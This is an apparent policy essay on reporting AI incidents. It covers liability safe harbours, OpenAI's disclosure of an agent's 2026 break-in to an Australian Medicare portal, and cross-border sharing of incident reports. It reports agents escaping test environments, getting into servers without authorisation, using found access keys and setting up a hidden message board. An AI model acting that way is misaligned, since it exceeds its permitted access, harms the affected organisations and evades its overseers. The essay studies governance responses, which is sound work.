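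Protecting staff can also change the company's decision. In the invented example, outsiders had a 10% chance of discovering the incident. Suppose 20 employees also know about it, and legal protection gives each of them a 2% chance of telling someone outside. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The chance that outsiders also miss the incident is 90% of that, or about 60%. The chance of discovery has risen from 10% to about 40%, enough to make the safe harbour work. Colleagues talk to one another, so their decisions would not be independent, but protecting them would still make discovery more likely, especially when many of them know.

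### The federal proposal to limit liability

In October 2026 the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned companies that they would not put up with late reporting, poor repairs or "a failure to take responsibility", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The leaders did not specify a penalty, and the first formal meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

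A month later, at a meeting on 12 November, task force officials tried a gentler approach. They urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this to an administration official who was not named because the meeting was not public. The task force officials argued that the agencies' existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

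Accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. Eastland's Bloomberg story describes an incentive for AI developers. Reuters, as relayed by EconoTimes, says the talks were about letting operators in banking, energy and emergency services disclose weaknesses and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It describes the talks as a discussion of possible approaches, not a new legal protection. Developers and operators need different rules, because a bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, while a developer that reports a break-out caused it.

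Even if agencies follow the advice, the incentive for developers looks weak. Federal agencies can hold back their own penalties, but they cannot stop private lawsuits or action by state attorneys general. In the invented example, waiving the regulatory penalty made no difference until discovery became more likely. No general federal law requires these reports, so a developer usually faces no federal penalty for not reporting. The time limit also makes it unclear whether a company that reported in the eleventh month would still be protected if an agency finished its inquiry in the fourteenth. Tying the protection to the date of the report would settle that.

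Companies may also wonder who will read their reports. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of the task force's leaders. His agency had raised the threat of legal action over unsafe AI products days after the White House signed its accord with developers. The FAA moved its reporting system to NASA to avoid this kind of overlap between collecting reports and enforcing rules.

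Developers that trust a technical agency's engineers with incident reports might be less willing to confide in political staff. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, is a technical agency that could receive such reports. But according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to that office informally. Congress could fix this problem by naming one recipient for incident reports and specifying who else may see them.

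### Whether immunity excuses negligence

Critics can argue that safe harbours excuse careless companies and leave victims to pay. The break-outs of 2026 support their case. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the failures came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting their keepers, and that security standards that are years old would have prevented them. Google's case fits that description, because leaving an internet connection open and giving a target a real company's name are ordinary mistakes. If Thallam is right, a waiver would forgive companies for skipping precautions they should have known about.

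A law can limit immunity to the report itself. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a wrong dose given to a child to a patient safety organisation, and the family's lawyers generally cannot use that analysis in court. They can still use the child's medical record and question the nurse. The same rule would protect victims less well in AI cases, because most of the other evidence is in the developer's logs. A law that keeps the report out of court should therefore require the developer to preserve those logs and let victims obtain the relevant parts.

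Victims have little legal redress to lose at present. Fischer and Presta explain that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acted by itself. They write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack. Victims might still sue for negligence, but only if they know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were in its servers until OpenAI disclosed it. A safe harbour that required companies to identify themselves to their victims, and did not limit private claims, would give victims more redress than they have when companies stay silent.

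Lawmakers can also exclude reckless conduct from protection, as the FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations and crimes, but it is hard to decide what counts as reckless. OpenAI's staff saw models reach the open internet in late May, and decided after another alert in June that the test could continue. Some people would call that reckless, and others an ordinary misjudgement. A company that cannot predict the answer may not risk reporting, and this uncertainty will be greatest for the companies with the most to confess. An exclusion based on facts would be easier to predict. It could apply, for example, when a company had switched off a required safeguard or had failed to fix the same fault after an earlier report.

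Separate channels for learning and enforcement would reduce the problem further. Developers could report near misses to a body that cannot fine anyone, and incidents with serious harm to a regulator that would not waive penalties for the harm itself. The boundary between the two channels would cause disputes, because a developer may not know on the first day whether its agent did any damage. It could report to the body without fining powers first and keep its protection for that report, but it would have to notify the regulator if serious harm emerged.

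Insurance could keep some pressure on careless companies even where a regulator waives its penalty. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce standards and review incidents. It argues that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. Neely cites the precedent of fire insurers, who funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because nobody else was testing whether new electrical devices would burn buildings down. But if premiums rise after every report, companies have one more reason not to report incidents. To avoid this, the insurer would have to charge members for poor safeguards, whether or not those had caused a reported incident, and refuse to cover incidents that a member had hidden.

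## Sharing reports between countries

An AI agent can break into computers outside its developer's country. The developer's government may never hear of it, and if it does, it often has no duty to tell the affected country. California's SB 53, for example, lets officials send a report to the federal government but does not require anyone to warn a foreign government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it for three months.

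### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as explaining that the model was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding them.

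Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal, run by the agency Services Australia, for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it took internal files as well as statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

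The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
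| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach | 9 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 4 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to review earlier training and test runs. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 29 days between discovery and notice to three. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything, or the nine days that the news stayed within the Australian government.

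OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified, so staff spent the next few days checking whether the vulnerability was real. In effect, OpenAI had reported an incident as a vulnerability. If OpenAI had written in the subject line that an AI agent had broken into the server in June, the email might have reached senior officials much sooner.

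The email to Services Australia also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later public statement, at the end of September, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency should replace stolen passwords and keys immediately, so this difference matters. It also suggests that waiting a month does not guarantee an accurate first report. An early notice with a promise of corrections would have been more useful.

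### Apologies and the government's review

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Fischer and Presta note that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). By then Albanese had softened his criticism, telling reporters that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's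 *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government, whose officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but none designed to recognise an accident of this kind. Because officials were unsure whether the incident was new, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

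In its apology, OpenAI named three other public bodies whose systems its agents had used. These cases are a good test of where to set a reporting threshold. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, which is a near miss. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used a public mapping tool, and the system returned internal settings and logs along with the statistics. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health department system. OpenAI thinks it is unclear how much of that information was supposed to be accessible.

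A rule requiring a report whenever an agent entered an outside system without authorisation would clearly cover the Medicare portal. It would not cover the failed attempts, and lawyers could argue about the other two cases. Lawmakers could settle the Victorian case by treating any key an agent finds for itself as unauthorised.

### What Australia plans to require

Australia was considering reporting rules before the public knew of the breach. On 18 September, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) drew attention to proposed national standards for AI companies and data centres that included safety arrangements for frontier models.

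The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, as well as cyber incidents involving agents. Such a duty would be much broader than the American state laws. It could cover the hidden message board that OpenAI's agents set up in the company's own systems, even if they had never attacked anyone. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no rule and has no start date.

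Albanese went further the same day, promising compulsory safeguards and a new safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* reports that the planned law, called the Australian AI Standards, would require rapid incident reporting, independent model evaluations, and security controls throughout development and deployment. The regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government had not set a date for introducing the bill, EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported. Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

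The threshold for reporting is still unsettled. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a duty to report hacks, but the review's wording would also cover misbehaviour that never leaves the developer's computers. "Rapid" is no more precise than "timely" in Singapore's 2024 framework, so the bill will need a deadline in hours or days.

Australia is also weighing a change to its criminal law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says the review's recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, where a company can be guilty if it lacked adequate procedures to stop its staff from paying bribes. Hacking laws usually require proof of intent, which an AI version of this offence would not. But a company that reported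 a break-out might then be confessing to a crime. If Australia adopts both the reporting requirement and the offence, it should decide at the same time whether prosecutors may use the reports.

The planned duties would apply to frontier developers that want to operate in Australia, including OpenAI. An agent from a developer that sells nothing in Australia could still break into an Australian server, and the regulator would then have to hear about it from the victim or another government.

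### Singapore's request and its proposed pilot

Singapore first asked the companies directly for early warning of incidents, at the October meetings with K Shanmugam, its coordinating minister for national security. *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) reports that one of the meetings included officials from the United Nations and seven other countries, among them Australia, China and the United States. Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the security firm Palo Alto Networks also took part. Shanmugam wanted information to come faster and to be of "a certain quality". He said the companies were generally cooperative, but that the talks were "a work in progress".

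Two weeks later, on 28 October, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot in which governments would share incident reports with one another. He was speaking at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would use the pilot to find practical difficulties before considering anything larger.

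Wong wants the pilot to include serious failures and near misses that reveal a significant risk, even if they cause no harm and no law requires a report. He pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models see failures too. The pilot could therefore collect reports from deployers, which the American state laws leave out. In the morphine case, a hospital in Singapore could report the wrong dose, and Singapore's government could warn other governments whose hospitals used the same chatbot.

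Wong took from aviation the practice of studying incidents and near misses to prevent repeats elsewhere. Aviation's rules on notifying other countries would also be useful here. The International Civil Aviation Organization requires the country where an accident happens to promptly notify the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the one where its operator is based. Those countries can send representatives to the investigation. An AI equivalent would have required Australia to tell the United States about the Medicare breach once it knew. It would also need a duty in the other direction, because a developer may know of a break-in before the victim does.

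AsiaOne's account names no country or company that had agreed to join. Under Wong's first step, the participants would have to decide, among other things, who would hold the reports and whether developers would have to contribute. He suggested that small groups of interested countries lead the work and build on existing efforts. That is a sensible way to start, since 22 governments would take a long time to agree on a form. But a pilot that neither the United States nor China joined would depend heavily on what developers chose to report.

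### The OECD's common form

In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It is meant to let countries describe incidents in the same way while keeping their own laws on who must report. Most of its 29 fields are optional. The compulsory ones cover basic facts, such as a title and a description of what happened. Other fields cover the harm and its severity, the people affected, the industry, the data and model, and the task the system was performing.

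For the Medicare breach, a government could fill in the date, the sector and the fact that the system had acted with little supervision, but probably not much about an unreleased model. Another government could still use the entry to search its own records for similar break-ins. A country can leave out optional fields for information it does not collect under its law, which reduces the burden of the long list. But two countries could both follow the framework and produce reports that share little beyond the basic facts.

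The OECD cannot require anyone to use its framework. The European Commission has said that its draft guidance and template for high-risk AI systems are meant to promote alignment with it, which is probably the framework's most important use so far. Singapore's pilot could adopt the framework too, but the participants would need to add categories for near misses, because the OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm.

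### China, South Korea and the global picture

China sets strict deadlines for victims of cyber incidents to report them. Under national measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report sufficiently serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. The lowest reportable grade includes leaks of personal data on more than one million people and direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A breach in which an agent copied only statistics, as happened in Australia, might fall below those thresholds.

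China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to developers and others that offer such services to the public. A company that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. That duty mainly covers what a model writes, so it is poorly suited to reporting a break-out.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks, and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act as passed sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident, so the ministry could know that a company has a good procedure and still not hear promptly about an incident.

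The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November study led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study also found clear gaps in exchanging risk information across borders and in joint exercises.

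The organisers warn against treating the sample as a ranking. Because the study used public documents, it may have missed confidential arrangements, and it ended before Australia announced its plans. Still, it suggests that many countries would have no reports of their own to contribute if they joined an exchange.

### What blocks an exchange

Governments can pass on only what they collect, and they collect different things because their reporting thresholds differ. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so California's law probably did not require a report. South Korea's law does not require reports of individual incidents, and people disagree about whether the EU's law covers an unreleased model. Three governments with AI laws might therefore have had nothing to send Australia. A common form would not solve this problem, because a government that had received no report would have nothing to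 enter on it.

Even when a government has a report, trade secrets can make it difficult to share. A developer may have told one regulator how it trains its agents or confines them during tests, and would not want that regulator to send the details to a country with a competing AI industry. The recipient usually would not need those details. Services Australia, for example, needed to know what the agent had done to its server, which files it had copied and whether it still had access, but not how OpenAI had trained the model.

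Security secrets are harder to separate from the useful part of a report. A description of how an agent got into a government portal can help other governments check their own, but attackers could also use it against any portal with the same weakness. Under Chinese rules from 2021, companies that make network products must report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days, and people who find undisclosed flaws may not share them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese lab that discovered an unpublished flaw through a break-out might break the law by sharing the details with a foreign regulator.

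Microsoft argued in 2022 that the Chinese state might be using reported flaws for attacks. The United States keeps some flaws secret for intelligence work, under a process that weighs their value against the risk to the public. Each country therefore has reason to suspect that the other would exploit a technical report before fixing the flaws it describes.

Governments can also be reluctant to share a report because they lose some control over when the public hears about the incident. The messages tabled in Australia show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A victim may also prefer that other countries never learn how easily an agent got in. An exchange would need firm rules on who may publish and when.

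### A common form, a central body or bilateral agreements

A common form is the easiest option to adopt because it needs no treaty or new office and lets each country keep its own thresholds. It would help researchers compare incidents, but Albanese would not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner.

A central body could receive reports and alert everyone at risk, an approach that has a precedent in nuclear power. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Within six months, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident could send radiation across their borders. The parallel with AI is fairly close, since Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion before the developer had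 explained it. But radiation is easy to measure and has an identifiable source, whereas an agent's country of origin may be unknown for weeks. A central body would also hold details of unrepaired weaknesses that many attackers would like to steal.

Bilateral agreements suit the most sensitive details. The EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that adequately protects it. The AI Office could use such an agreement to give an Australian regulator facts that OpenAI had reported in Brussels. But the 22 countries at the October meeting would need 231 agreements to cover every pair. Small countries would probably get theirs last, although an AI agent can reach their servers just as easily.

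After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel can be valuable even if the two countries share no technical lessons. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, so that neither would mistake it for an attack. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese electricity network, a quick message admitting the accident could serve the same purpose, though other countries would learn nothing from it.

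Governments can combine these options, using a common form to share lessons and bilateral agreements to share secrets. The most urgent measure is simpler than any of them. Every government could publish one address for urgent reports about AI agents, with staff on duty at all hours and instructions on whom to wake. More than 100 countries have named contacts in a UN directory for cyber incidents since 2024, but that directory is for governments, and OpenAI needed an address that a company could use. Developers could promise to notify that address within a day or two of learning that an agent had entered a system in the country. In Australia, this would have saved most of the nine days and nearly all of the 29, without requiring any government to reveal a secret.
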